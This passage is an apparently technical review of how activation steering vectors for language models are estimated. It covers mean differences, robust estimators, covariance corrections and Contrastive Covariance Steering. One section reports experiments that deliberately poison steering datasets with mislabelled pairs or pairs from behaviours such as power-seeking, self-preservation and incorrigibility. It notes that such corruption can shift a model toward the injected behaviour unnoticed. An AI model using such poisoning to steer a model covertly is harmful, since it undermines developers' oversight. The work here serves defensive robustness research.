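If the three differing pairs are noise, with errors that average zero, the mean is a sensible estimate of the common direction and uses all ten pairs. If they are bad data, the right direction is (1, 0) and the mean is about 29 degrees off, which reduces the effect on the other seven fairly little, from 2 to 1.76. If they are a real group, steering along the mean has almost no effect on them, whereas the compromise direction (0.6, 0.8) would help both groups about equally.

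### Opposing examples cancel

Suppose the three were instead mislabelled copies of the seven, at (−2, 0). The mean would be (0.8, 0), which has the right direction but only 40% of the right length. A higher steering strength would make up for the shorter length. If five of the ten pairs were mislabelled, the mean would be zero. In real data it would be close to zero, and noise would determine its direction.

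A mean near zero can have two causes. If half the pairs are mislabelled, a good steering direction exists, but the mislabelled pairs cancel out the correct ones in the average. If the two halves are real groups that need steering in opposite directions, no single vector helps both.

Averages can also hide large effects on inputs that steering should leave alone. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, using a model that generates particle collisions, where they could measure the outcome exactly. They wanted to shift the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle, without disturbing events at lower masses. They built their steering directions from the gradients of the mass.

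A direction based on mean gradients changed the number of events in each low-mass bin by 36% on average, compared with 11% for a direction based on squared responses that shifted the Z boson by a similar amount. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues point out that individual responses can be large and still cancel in the mean. Squaring prevents this cancellation, which is an advantage here because the aim is to avoid changing low-mass events in either direction.

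### Group sizes set the direction

The standard mean difference gives every pair equal weight, so a group's influence depends on how many of its pairs happen to be in the dataset. (Groups with longer differences also count for more.) If the (−1, 2) group makes up a share p of the toy dataset, the mean is (2 − 3p, 2p). The effects per unit length are then:

| Share of the (−1, 2) group | Effect on the (2, 0) group | Effect on the (−1, 2) group |
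|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.99 | −0.76 |
| 20% | 1.92 | −0.41 |
| 30% | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 1.34 |

The effect on the (−1, 2) group changes sign when that group makes up two sevenths of the data, or about 29%. Its share in the original toy dataset is just above this, at 30%. Suppose again that the seven pairs are about money and the three about health. Adding one more valid money pair lowers the health share to 27% and changes the effect on health questions from 0.08 to −0.07, while making the vector slightly better for money questions.

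How well the vector works depends on whether the proportions in the dataset match those in the inputs the model will receive, so collecting more pairs in the same proportions would not help. If health questions make up 10% of both the dataset and the deployment inputs, the vector works reasonably well on average but has the reverse effect on every health question. Researchers could weight the groups differently, but they would first have to know which group each pair belongs to.

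## Medians, trimmed means and other outlier-resistant estimators

Robust estimators limit how far any minority of unusual examples can pull the result, so they don't need group labels. This helps if the unusual examples are contamination, but it can do harm if they are a valid subpopulation.

### How the estimators work

For each coordinate (each number in the vector), the coordinate-wise median sorts the examples' values and takes the middle one.

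The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values of each coordinate, but it drops a chosen share from both ends and averages the rest. It can therefore drop an example's value in one coordinate and keep it in another. Some papers, including *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), use "trimmed mean" for a different method, which discards whole examples far from the mean.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. The mean minimises the total squared distance instead, so distant examples have more influence on it. The geometric median has no general formula, but the Weiszfeld algorithm finds it step by step. It starts at the mean and repeatedly takes a weighted average of the examples, weighting each example by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate.

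Median of means splits the examples into blocks, averages each block, and takes the coordinate-wise median of those averages.

Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, start from a median of means and then correct it:

1. Compute a preliminary centre c by applying median of means to some of the examples.
2. Set aside the t examples farthest from c.
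3. For each remaining example x that did not help to determine c, compute x − c. Add these up, divide by the total number of examples n, and add the result to c.

Examples that step 3 leaves out count as if they were exactly at c. The standard version in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) uses half the examples for step 1 and sets t to the expected number of bad examples. If 10% of the examples are expected to be bad, the preliminary centre gets 50 to 60% of the weight in the final estimate.

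### What they do to the toy groups

In the toy dataset, seven differences are at (2, 0) and three at (−1, 2). The middle value is 2 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so the coordinate-wise median is (2, 0). The geometric median is also (2, 0), because moving away from a point that holds more than half of the examples always increases the total distance to all of them.

The trimmed mean depends on how much it trims. The table gives each vector's effects per unit length, as before.

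| Estimator | Vector | Effect on the seven | Effect on the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | (1.25, 0.5) | 1.86 | −0.19 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | (1.5, 0.33) | 1.95 | −0.54 |
| Trimmed mean, 30% from each end | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 |

The plain mean has a very small positive effect on the three, and even the lightest trimming makes that effect negative. In each coordinate, 10% trimming removes one value from the seven and one from the three, which reduces the minority's share from 30% to 25%. The effect changes sign when that share falls below two sevenths, or about 29%.

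Median of means gives (2, 0) if every example is its own block. With five blocks of two, the result depends on how the examples are randomly split. In two thirds of splits, the three minority examples fall into three different blocks, so most blocks are mixed and the estimate is (0.5, 1), which helps both groups. In the remaining third, the estimate is (2, 0).

Choosing a median therefore means assuming that the minority is wrong. If the three are contamination, (2, 0) is the right answer, but if they are a real group, the vector has the reverse effect on all of them. A researcher who tests the vector only on typical examples would see an improvement in both cases.

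If the three are noise, a median is slightly less accurate than the mean. When the noise is normally distributed and the sample is large, the coordinate-wise median is about as accurate as a mean taken over 64% as many examples. On clean, normally distributed data, Anderson and Phillips found no estimator noticeably better than the plain mean, and the coordinate-wise median and median of means were slightly worse. If the noise is skewed, the median and the mean estimate different quantities, so they would disagree even with unlimited clean data.

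### Breakdown points and the choice of axes

The breakdown point is the smallest share of examples someone would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean, one example is enough. The values for median of means and Lee-Valiant in this table assume ten blocks, the default Anderson and Phillips use.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Depends on the axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One example | No |
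| Coordinate-wise median | Half of the examples | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Just over the share cut from each end | Yes |
| Geometric median | Half of the examples | No |
| Median of means | Five examples | Yes |
| Lee-Valiant | Five examples | Yes, through its preliminary centre |

Five extreme examples can ruin a median of means with ten blocks if each falls in a different block, because one can ruin a block's average and the median fails once half the averages are ruined. With 800 examples, that is a breakdown point of 0.6%. The Lee-Valiant estimator has the same weakness because it starts from a median of means.

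The last column is about describing the same activations with rotated axes. Suppose three activation differences are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values in each coordinate are zero, so the coordinate-wise median is the zero vector, which would not steer at all. All three differences have a positive component along (1, 1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points in that direction, all three have a first coordinate of 0.58, and so does their coordinate-wise median. The geometric median is the same point whichever axes we use, and its coordinates in the original axes are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

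Acharya and colleagues give a related reason to prefer the geometric median. They combine scores from several language-model judges, each of which rates a response on a few attributes. On a scale from 0 to 5, a faulty judge might give scores of 0 and 5 when the true scores are both 2.5. Each score is within the permitted range, but the pair is far from the truth. The geometric median gives such a pair less weight because it uses the distance between whole vectors.

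A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited error. Mislabelled and misfiled pairs usually produce activations of ordinary size, so the practical danger is a moderate error in direction, which a high breakdown point does not rule out.

### More dimensions than examples

Steering datasets usually have a few hundred pairs, while each activation has thousands of numbers. Acharya and colleagues give a bound for the geometric median that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If at least 70% of the examples lie within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 1.11r of that point, wherever the other examples are. In the toy dataset, the seven are identical, so r can be as small as we like and the geometric median must lie exactly on them.

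In real steering data, r is large. With the noise model from earlier and a norm ratio of 2, a typical difference is about 1.7 times as far from the true mean as zero is. The bound then allows an error of 1.9 times the length of the true mean, so it doesn't rule out an estimate of zero. Acharya and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their vectors have only four or five scores.

The same geometry makes the geometric median behave more like the mean. Suppose the toy example has many pairs, still split 70:30, and each difference also has independent noise spread over thousands of other dimensions. Every distance now includes roughly the same amount of noise, so the Weiszfeld weights become more equal. If the noise gives a norm ratio of 2, the geometric median is about (1.5, 0.33) in the original two coordinates. At a ratio of 4, it is about (1.17, 0.55), close to the mean of (1.1,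 0.6), and its effect on the minority is only −0.05. Noise therefore weakens both the median's protection against contamination and its harm to a real subpopulation.

Anderson and Phillips tested a hard case of this kind on artificial data with 500 dimensions. They placed the bad examples in a tight cluster, as far from the true mean as a typical good example. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a simplified Lee-Valiant estimator all did much worse than the best methods, and at high corruption they seemed to do worse than the plain mean. Median of means did nearly as well as the best methods except at high corruption.

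Most of the best methods identified outliers by unusual variance instead of unusual distance. A cluster of bad examples that shifts the mean also adds variance along the line from the good examples to the cluster. Eigenvector filtering finds the direction of greatest variance, removes the examples farthest out along it, and repeats until the variance falls below a threshold. Quantum entropy scoring is similar but scores each example on many directions at once.

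The original thresholds assume many more examples than dimensions. With 500 clean examples in 500 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample will be about (1 + √(500/500))² = 4 by chance alone. The original threshold for 10% contamination is about 1.7, so the filter would flag the clean data as contaminated and start removing good examples.

With 10% simple corruption, the plain mean had an error of 2.5, while eigenvector filtering had an error of 13.5 and quantum entropy scoring 20.8. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to allow for the number of dimensions, which reduced the two filters' errors to 1.07 and 1.04, about the error expected from averaging only the good examples. But the corrected threshold still requires knowing how the good examples vary, and for activations, researchers usually have to estimate this from the same contaminated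 data.

The theoretical guarantees are even further from steering practice. The guarantees for filtering methods require a number of examples on the order of the dimension divided by the square of the contaminated fraction. For 4,096 dimensions and 10% contamination, that is about 410,000 examples, before constant factors.

Lee and Valiant's theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution that may produce occasional extreme values, so it doesn't cover deliberate corruption. Even with its loosest permitted settings, it requires about 28 billion examples and an effective dimension (the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction) of at least 118 million. The effective dimension can't exceed the actual number of dimensions, so activations with 4,096 dimensions can't meet this condition. Lee and Valiant didn't try to make these constants small, but the theorem gives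 no reason to expect their estimator to work for steering.

More data would not remove all of the error either. *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (Peng, Prasadan and Neykov, 2026) studies an adversary who inspects the data and then replaces a share ε of it. If all we know about the noise is that its variance in any direction is at most σ², no estimator can guarantee an average squared error below a constant times εσ², however many examples we collect. For symmetric noise, the limit falls to a constant times ε²σ², which at 10% contamination is ten times lower, ignoring the constants.

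### Deliberately corrupted steering datasets

Since the guarantees don't apply, the best evidence comes from experiments. Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted steering datasets for three open-weight chat models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The six target behaviours were coordinating with other AIs, short-sightedness, seeking power, seeking wealth, self-preservation and incorrigibility (resisting correction). All six can be steered well with clean data.

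Each dataset had 1,000 contrastive pairs, 800 for computing the vector and 200 for testing. Anderson and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs, measured the average logit difference on the test questions, and averaged the results over three runs. They tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a corrupted vector that was too short steered too weakly.

They found that steering generally tolerates corruption of 10 to 20% of the pairs, but the effect of higher levels depended on the type of corruption:

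- For random corruption, they replaced pairs with activations from strings of random characters. This had little effect on steering in most cases.
- For mislabelling, steering became significantly weaker for most behaviours once more than 20% of the pairs were wrong.
- For coordinated corruption, they replaced pairs with pairs for one of the other five behaviours. This did the most damage when the two behaviours had steering vectors that pointed in roughly opposite directions. It weakened the target behaviour and usually shifted the model towards the injected one.

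In most of these experiments, the Lee-Valiant estimator removed much of the damage caused by corruption. With random corruption, it matched the vector from the clean pairs alone up to 30% corruption. With mislabelling, it came close to the clean result except at 40%. It performed similarly to the clean vector when the injected behaviour pointed the opposite way, and it had almost no effect on uncorrupted datasets.

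The results were mostly similar across the three models, although in a minority of cases the injected pairs failed to strengthen the injected behaviour in Mistral or OLMo. The share of target answers and a language model's ratings of free responses showed much the same pattern, though the ratings were noisier. Scores on a small general-knowledge test changed little, so a corrupted vector could go unnoticed if developers only checked that the model still worked.

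### Damage to length and damage to direction

Much of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Let s be the clean mean difference and p the share of corrupted pairs. Random text should have about the same average activation in both classes, so replacing pairs with it shrinks the difference to about (1 − p)s. Each mislabelled pair cancels a correct one, which leaves (1 − 2p)s. If the corrupted pairs come from another behaviour with steering vector u, the result is (1 − p)s + pu, which usually points in a different direction from s.

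The next table shows the results of these formulas at 30% corruption, with no sampling error and with s and u the same length. It uses two cosines that Anderson and colleagues measured between pairs of behaviours.

| Corrupted pairs | Length along the clean vector | Angle from the clean vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 70% | 0° |
| Mislabelled pairs | 40% | 0° |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 with the target | 50% | 24° |
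| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 with the target | 94% | 11° |

The measured vectors followed the same pattern. Random corruption hardly changed the direction but made the vector shorter, and mislabelling made it much shorter. Only coordinated corruption systematically changed the direction.

As with the mislabelled pairs in the toy dataset, a higher steering strength can make up for lost length. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a method that tunes its strength could be almost immune to mislabelling. However, the questions used for tuning would need correct labels. For mislabelled pairs, Lee-Valiant pointed in about the same direction as the plain mean and helped mainly by restoring length, so some of its advantage might disappear if both vectors were tuned for strength.

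Changing the steering strength can't correct the direction, but steering tolerates moderate errors in direction. In a separate test, Anderson and colleagues added artificial activations to rotate the vector by a chosen angle. Performance tended to fall as the angle grew, but it varied a lot between runs, and some changes of angle improved it. They describe steering as effective within a cone of directions.

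When the clean vector and the injected vector u have a cosine of −0.67, the clean vector steers strongly against the injected behaviour. If their lengths are equal, the cosine between the corrupted vector and u is still −0.31 at 30% corruption and about zero at 40%. The injected behaviour then becomes more common mainly because the corrupted vector no longer suppresses it, rather than because it promotes it.

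### When the injected behaviour resembles the target

Lee-Valiant was less reliable when the target and injected behaviours had similar steering vectors. Corruption did less harm in these cases and sometimes improved steering towards the target, perhaps because the vector captured a broader set of related concepts. Lee-Valiant still usually reduced the influence of the injected behaviour.

For example, Anderson and colleagues corrupted the wealth-seeking dataset with power-seeking pairs. The vectors for the two behaviors have a cosine of 0.77. The Lee-Valiant vector was closer to the power-seeking vector than the plain mean was, because the estimator had treated wealth-seeking examples as the outliers.

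This can happen because Lee-Valiant discards examples by distance, regardless of which behaviour is intended. If two groups overlap, the preliminary centre lies near both, and the farthest examples tend to come from whichever group is more spread out. The estimator could therefore keep a compact group of injected pairs and discard varied examples of the target behaviour. Even when all the examples are valid, it could keep a compact minority and discard examples from a more varied majority.

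Anderson and colleagues also tried median of means, quantum entropy scoring and a coordinate-wise pruning method. All of them did consistently worse than Lee-Valiant, and most gave almost the same results as the plain mean of the corrupted data. Quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the activations not being normally distributed and to the data having more dimensions than examples.

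This almost reverses the ranking on Anderson and Phillips's artificial data, where quantum entropy scoring with the corrected threshold was the most consistent method. Breakdown points are no better a guide, since the coordinate-wise methods can have a much higher breakdown point than Lee-Valiant. Researchers should therefore choose between robust estimators for steering by testing them on real activations.

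Using 8,068 training pairs instead of 800 gave more examples than dimensions and made the results vary less between runs, but corruption still did damage and Lee-Valiant still removed only part of it. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result that some of the error from contamination doesn't shrink with more data.

### Robust class means or a robust mean of differences

One way to make the mean difference robust is to compute a robust mean for each class and subtract one from the other. The other is to compute the activation difference for each pair and take a robust mean of those differences. Both give the same result with plain means, but generally not with robust ones.

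Suppose there are three pairs of examples, and each example's activation is a single number. The positive activations are 1, 5 and 6, and the negative ones, in the same order, are 0, 1 and 5. The class medians are 5 and 1, which differ by 4. The paired differences are 1, 4 and 1, and their median is 1. With means, both calculations give 2. Unlike the mean difference, the median of the differences also depends on how the examples are paired.

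Paired differences seem the safer choice because the shared topic cancels, so an unusual topic wouldn't make a valid pair look like an outlier. A mislabelled pair should also be easier to find, because its difference has the opposite sign.

Anderson and colleagues found the reverse when they corrupted the coordination dataset with incorrigibility pairs. Robust means of paired differences gave no consistent improvement and typically removed less of the corruption than robust class means did.

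One possible explanation is that subtracting within pairs removes topic information that could help an estimator recognise misfiled pairs. Questions about incorrigibility differ from questions about coordinating with other AIs in many ways unrelated to the answer, and those differences appear in the activations of both classes. If this explanation is right, paired differences might do better against mislabelling, where the topic doesn't help, but a comparison on a single combination of behaviours can't settle that.

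### Extreme activations

A few activations with very large values can also pull the mean away from the typical example, even in a dataset with no bad examples. Simon, Adams and Zou compared the mean activation with the geometric median in 19 models of language, images and biological data (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They were looking for a central point to use when training sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features.

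In 15 of the 19 models, the mean and the geometric median agreed closely. The exceptions were two versions of DINOv3, a vision model, and two of ModernBERT, a language model that encodes text but doesn't generate it. In these four, the mean was 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. In three of them, it also pointed in a very different direction, with cosines between 0.29 and 0.72. A small fraction of tokens with extremely long activations caused these differences. Trimmed means and the coordinate-wise median gave nearly the same result as the geometric median.

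These comparisons concern the average activation, not the difference between two classes. Extreme tokens that occur equally in both classes would largely cancel in a mean difference. Simon and colleagues also discuss coordinates that are large for every token, and such a constant offset cancels completely. Steering vectors computed from a single token position, such as the answer letter, may never include the extreme tokens. The risk is greater for vectors averaged over whole passages, like the one for backtracking, because one class may happen to contain more extreme tokens.

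The geometric median and the mean seem to give similar directions on ordinary steering data. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) built vectors for individual concepts in Gemma 2 9B by contrasting each concept with 152 neutral words. The median and mean versions had a cosine similarity of 0.94, or an angle of about 20 degrees.

If the two vectors diverge, comparing their lengths can suggest why. In all four of Simon and colleagues' exceptions, extreme activations made the mean longer than the geometric median. Groups that point in different directions tend to make the mean shorter, as in the toy dataset, where its length is 1.25 and the geometric median's is 2. A shorter mean is therefore a reason to look for separate groups before discarding any examples.

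## Directions corrected for the spread of activations

Covariance corrections give less weight to directions in activation space along which activations of the same class vary a lot, whereas robust estimators reweight individual examples. A covariance-corrected vector usually separates the two classes better than an uncorrected one, but it often steers worse.

### Fisher's linear discriminant

Let s be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, averaged over the two classes. Along a direction w, the class means are w·s apart, and activations of the same class have variance wᵀΣw. Fisher's criterion compares the two:

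J(w) = (w·s)² / (wᵀΣw)

This is the square of the separation measure d′, computed along any direction instead of only along the mean difference. The direction that maximises it is Fisher's linear discriminant, and finding it is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

The maximum is easy to find after a change of variables. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and let u = Σ^½w. The denominator becomes the squared length of u, and the numerator becomes the squared inner product of u with Σ^−½s. The ratio then depends only on the angle between these two vectors, and it is largest when they are parallel. Setting u = Σ^−½s and converting back gives

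w = Σ⁻¹s

The discriminant is the inverse within-class covariance times the mean difference s. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each coordinate of s by that coordinate's within-class variance.

If the classes share a covariance Σ, multiplying every activation by Σ^−½ gives each class the same spread in all directions. This change of variables is called whitening. In whitened coordinates, the difference between the class means is the best direction for separating the classes.

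The toy dataset specifies only activation differences, so we assume that within each class the activations themselves have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The mean difference is (1.1, 0.6), so the discriminant is (1.1/4, 0.6/0.25) = (0.275, 2.4). The angle between the discriminant and the mean difference is about 55 degrees (cosine 0.58).

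The discriminant separates the classes much better, with a d′ of 1.32 compared with 0.71 along the mean difference. But its steering effect per unit length is only 0.23 on the seven examples, compared with 1.87 on the other three. Its average effect over all ten is 0.72, compared with 1.25 for the mean difference. In the toy model, any direction other than the mean difference has a smaller average effect, because a direction's average effect is the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between them.

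The discriminant seems to favour the minority only because of the variances we chose. With variances of 1 and 4, it would be (1.1, 0.15), and its effects would be 1.98 on the seven and −0.72 on the three. The spread of the activations thus determines which group benefits, even though it gives no information about how either group responds to steering.

### Too few examples to invert the covariance

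With 250 pairs, the deviations of each class from its own mean span at most 249 dimensions. The two classes together span at most 498 of the 4,096 dimensions in a Llama 2-7B-Chat activation. The measured variance is therefore zero in at least 3,598 dimensions, and inverting the covariance would mean dividing by those zeros.

Variance estimates improve slowly with more data. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we have 16,384 activations, four times the number of dimensions. The measured variances will still range from about 0.25 to 2.25 by chance. The inverse covariance matrix gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most.

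The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with a weighted average of Σ and a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

(1 − λ)Σ + λτI

Here τ is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the result is Fisher's discriminant. At λ = 1, the covariance has no influence on the direction, and the result is the mean difference. For the toy dataset with variances of 4 and 0.25, the path between them looks like this:

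| Shrinkage weight λ | Cosine with the mean difference | Effect on the seven | Effect on the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.08 |

A weight of 0.5 happens to help both groups about equally, but shrinkage isn't designed to do this. Standard methods choose λ to get an accurate covariance estimate or classifier. For steering, it would make more sense to choose λ by measuring steering effects on separate validation inputs.

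### How far apart the two directions can be

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove a lower bound on the cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference. It depends on the covariance's condition number κ, which is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest:

cosine ≥ 1/κ

For a mean difference s of length 1, the cosine is sᵀΣ⁻¹s divided by the length of Σ⁻¹s. The numerator is at least 1 divided by the largest variance, and the denominator is at most 1 divided by the smallest, so the cosine is at least the smallest variance divided by the largest. By the lemma, the two directions coincide if and only if the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the spread, which is always true when the spread is equal in all directions.

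Pham and colleagues conclude that the discriminant and the mean difference are strongly aligned when the condition number κ is bounded, but their bound is weak unless κ is close to 1. In the toy example κ is 16, so the lemma guarantees a cosine of only 0.06. The lowest possible cosine for a given κ is 2√κ/(κ + 1), which is 0.47 for κ = 16 and 0.02 for κ = 10,000. The lemma does guarantee that the discriminant never points against the mean difference. Shrinkage lowers κ and so raises the bound.

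### Reading a concept and writing it

A classifier detects a concept in an activation, while steering adds the concept to an activation. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke, Görgen and colleagues, 2014), a paper on brain recordings, distinguishes filters, which extract a signal from the measurements, from patterns, which describe how the signal appears in them.

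Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background hum, and a second sensor records only the hum. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first sensor. The second sensor records no signal, but the filter still gives it a large weight to cancel the hum.

Adding the pattern to the readings raises the signal by 1 and leaves the hum unchanged. Adding the filter changes the readings as if the signal had risen by 2 and the hum had fallen by 1.

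Haufe and colleagues also convert a filter into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. For Fisher's discriminant, this cancels the inverse and returns the mean difference s. Whitening leads to the same result. If we compute the mean difference in whitened coordinates, we have to undo the whitening before adding it to an activation, which gives back s. It becomes Σ⁻¹s in the original coordinates only when we use it to read activations.

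In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark study how language models represent true and false statements. They multiply the mean difference by the inverse covariance when classifying new statements from the same distribution, but add the mean difference itself when intervening on the model. They find that mean differences influence the model's output more than directions from other classifiers that generalise about equally well.

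A correction might help with reading and not with steering because a classifier has to compare activations from different texts, and variation in topic interferes with that comparison. Steering changes the activation of a single text, whose topic is the same with and without the vector, so there is no topic variation to cancel.

The pattern isn't necessarily the better vector to add, because the model's later layers may also apply something like a filter to the activation. If they subtract the second sensor from the first, a push of length 1 along the filter changes their result by 1.41, while a push of the same length along the pattern changes it by 1. The filter would then steer more strongly, but it would also disturb the hum. Experiments are needed to determine which vector works better.

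Pham and colleagues compared the discriminant with the mean difference in two language models, scaling both vectors to the same length. Adding the discriminant steered less well overall than adding the mean difference, and the gap was larger when they instead removed each direction from the activations. They suspect that they had too few examples to estimate the covariance reliably. The small amount of regularisation they used may have made this worse, because it lets directions with almost no measured variance dominate the result. Their comparison is evidence against the discriminant as researchers can compute it in practice, but weaker evidence about how it would perform with an accurate covariance. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of detecting and steering directions, described earlier, also counts against the discriminant.

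### Correcting for the spread of the differences

If topic variation doesn't matter for steering, the covariance D of the activation differences may be more relevant than the covariance of the activations. In the toy model, the effect of steering along v on an example is the inner product of v with that example's difference, so the effect's variance across examples is vᵀDv. Using D in Fisher's criterion therefore favours directions whose average effect is large compared with its variation between examples.

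For the toy dataset, this gives (0.55, 0.83), the one direction that has the same effect on the three examples as on the seven. The effect is 1.11 on each example, only slightly lower than the average of 1.25 from the mean difference. The covariance D has zero variance along this direction, so the formula needs a tiny amount of shrinkage.

This would be good if the three examples are a real group. If they are contamination, the correction weakens the effect on valid examples to improve it on bad ones.

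A direction corrected for the spread of activations would also be easy to overfit. With 250 differences in 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always a direction along which all the training pairs differ by exactly the same amount, even if the differences are pure noise. A fair test would need heavy shrinkage and new inputs.

### Separation along the discriminant

Braun checked whether the link between separability and steerability also holds along other directions, including the discriminant. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun computed the discriminant from 500 positive and 500 negative activations. Across the behaviours, d′ along the discriminant did not correlate significantly with d′ along the mean difference, but each correlated significantly with d′ along the direction of a logistic regression classifier.

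Along the discriminant, the classes did not overlap even for the least steerable behaviours. Braun takes this as a sign that the activation clusters have a complex geometry. A simpler explanation is overfitting, because the thesis measured separation on the same activations used to fit the discriminant. With only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always some direction that projects all the positives onto one point and all the negatives onto another, even if the labels are random.

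The thesis concludes that separation predicts reliable steering whichever projection one uses. Its evidence for the discriminant is inconsistent, since according to a caption in the appendix, discriminability does not change significantly as steerability decreases. Fitting the discriminant on half of the activations and measuring d′ on the other half would show whether discriminability and steerability are really related.

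### Contrastive Covariance Steering

The mean difference can have a topic confound, which the distinction between filters and patterns doesn't remove. If the examples of a concept are mostly about one topic, the class means also differ in topic, and the vector pushes the model towards that topic. Contrastive pairs largely avoid this because both texts in a pair share a topic, but many datasets have no pairs.

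Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to filter out such confounds by using examples of other concepts. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), has four steps:

1. Average the activations over the tokens of each prompt, and compute a mean for each concept. Average these means to get the grand mean.
2. Subtract the grand mean from the target concept's mean. Call the result δ.
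3. For each concept c, compute the scatter S_c, which is its within-class covariance plus the outer product of its own displacement from the grand mean. Then compute A = S_target − r × (average S_c of the other concepts), where r sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Find the k directions with the largest eigenvalues of A, and keep only the part of δ that lies in the space they span.

The third step favours directions along which the target concept's activations lie far from the grand mean and the other concepts' activations lie close to it. If the other concepts' examples cover many topics, topic directions get a large penalty and the fourth step removes them.

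Unlike Fisher's method, which rescales every direction by its inverse variance, CCS either keeps a direction at its original scale or drops it, so it never inverts a covariance. CCS also rewards variation within the target class, which Fisher's method penalises. The difference Xenos and colleagues themselves stress is that Fisher's analysis with many classes finds one space for all of them, while CCS finds a separate space for each target.

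Rewarding variation within the target class could be risky when the class contains distinct groups. If the ten toy differences are activations of the target concept, measured from the grand mean, and the other concepts vary equally in all directions, CCS with k = 1 returns the top singular vector of the toy dataset, which has the reverse effect on three of the ten. With k = 2, it removes nothing and returns the mean. Small values of k are common in practice. On one benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, tuning selected k = 1 for 17 of 50 concepts.

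### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested whether the projection removes confounds by deliberately introducing one. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended concepts such as words related to fishing, and grouped the examples into five topics. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A language model scored the steered responses from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

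| Method | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement δ without projection | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| CCS | about 0.62 (implied) | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| δ with the known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 | – |

The loss without projection is (0.565 − 0.306)/0.565, or 46%, matching the abstract. The abstract gives the loss for CCS as 12%, and the text equivalently reports that CCS retains 88% of its score on the natural mix. The 12% can't be recalculated because the text doesn't give that score. The table's 0.62 is 0.543 divided by 0.88.

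The scores on the skewed data support the main claim even without the percentage. CCS uses no topic labels, yet it closes about 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the one from which Xenos and colleagues removed the topic using such labels.

The test covers a confound that varies among the other concepts, the case CCS suits best. If the target's examples were all long and every other concept's examples were equally short, length would distinguish the target just as the concept does, and the objective would favour keeping length in the direction.

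### Benchmark results

Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four benchmarks (AxBench, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness). CCS scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, although the margins varied. On personality traits in Llama, it scored 83.1 out of 100 and the runner-up 82.9.

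CCS made its largest relative gains on AxBench, where it beat the next-best steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points (48 to 70%) and the mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points (75 to 151%). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher on AxBench, at about 1 compared with 0.84 for the best CCS result, but CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks.

Several things besides the projection contributed to these gains:

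- **The reference point.** The baseline subtracts the mean of a set without the concept, while CCS subtracts the grand mean of all the concepts. On AxBench, projecting δ added only 0.17 to 0.19 points, so the change of reference point accounts for about half or more of the gain over the mean difference.
- **Tuning.** Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept by cross-validation. With k = 32 and r = 1 throughout, CCS beat every other method in 10 of the 12 combinations, and its AxBench scores were 0.14 to 0.19 points lower. They also chose each method's steering strength by its highest score, without cross-validation.
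- **The other concepts.** Adding 5 to 10 other concepts improved the scores markedly. The average peaked at 0.814 with 20 and declined with 50.

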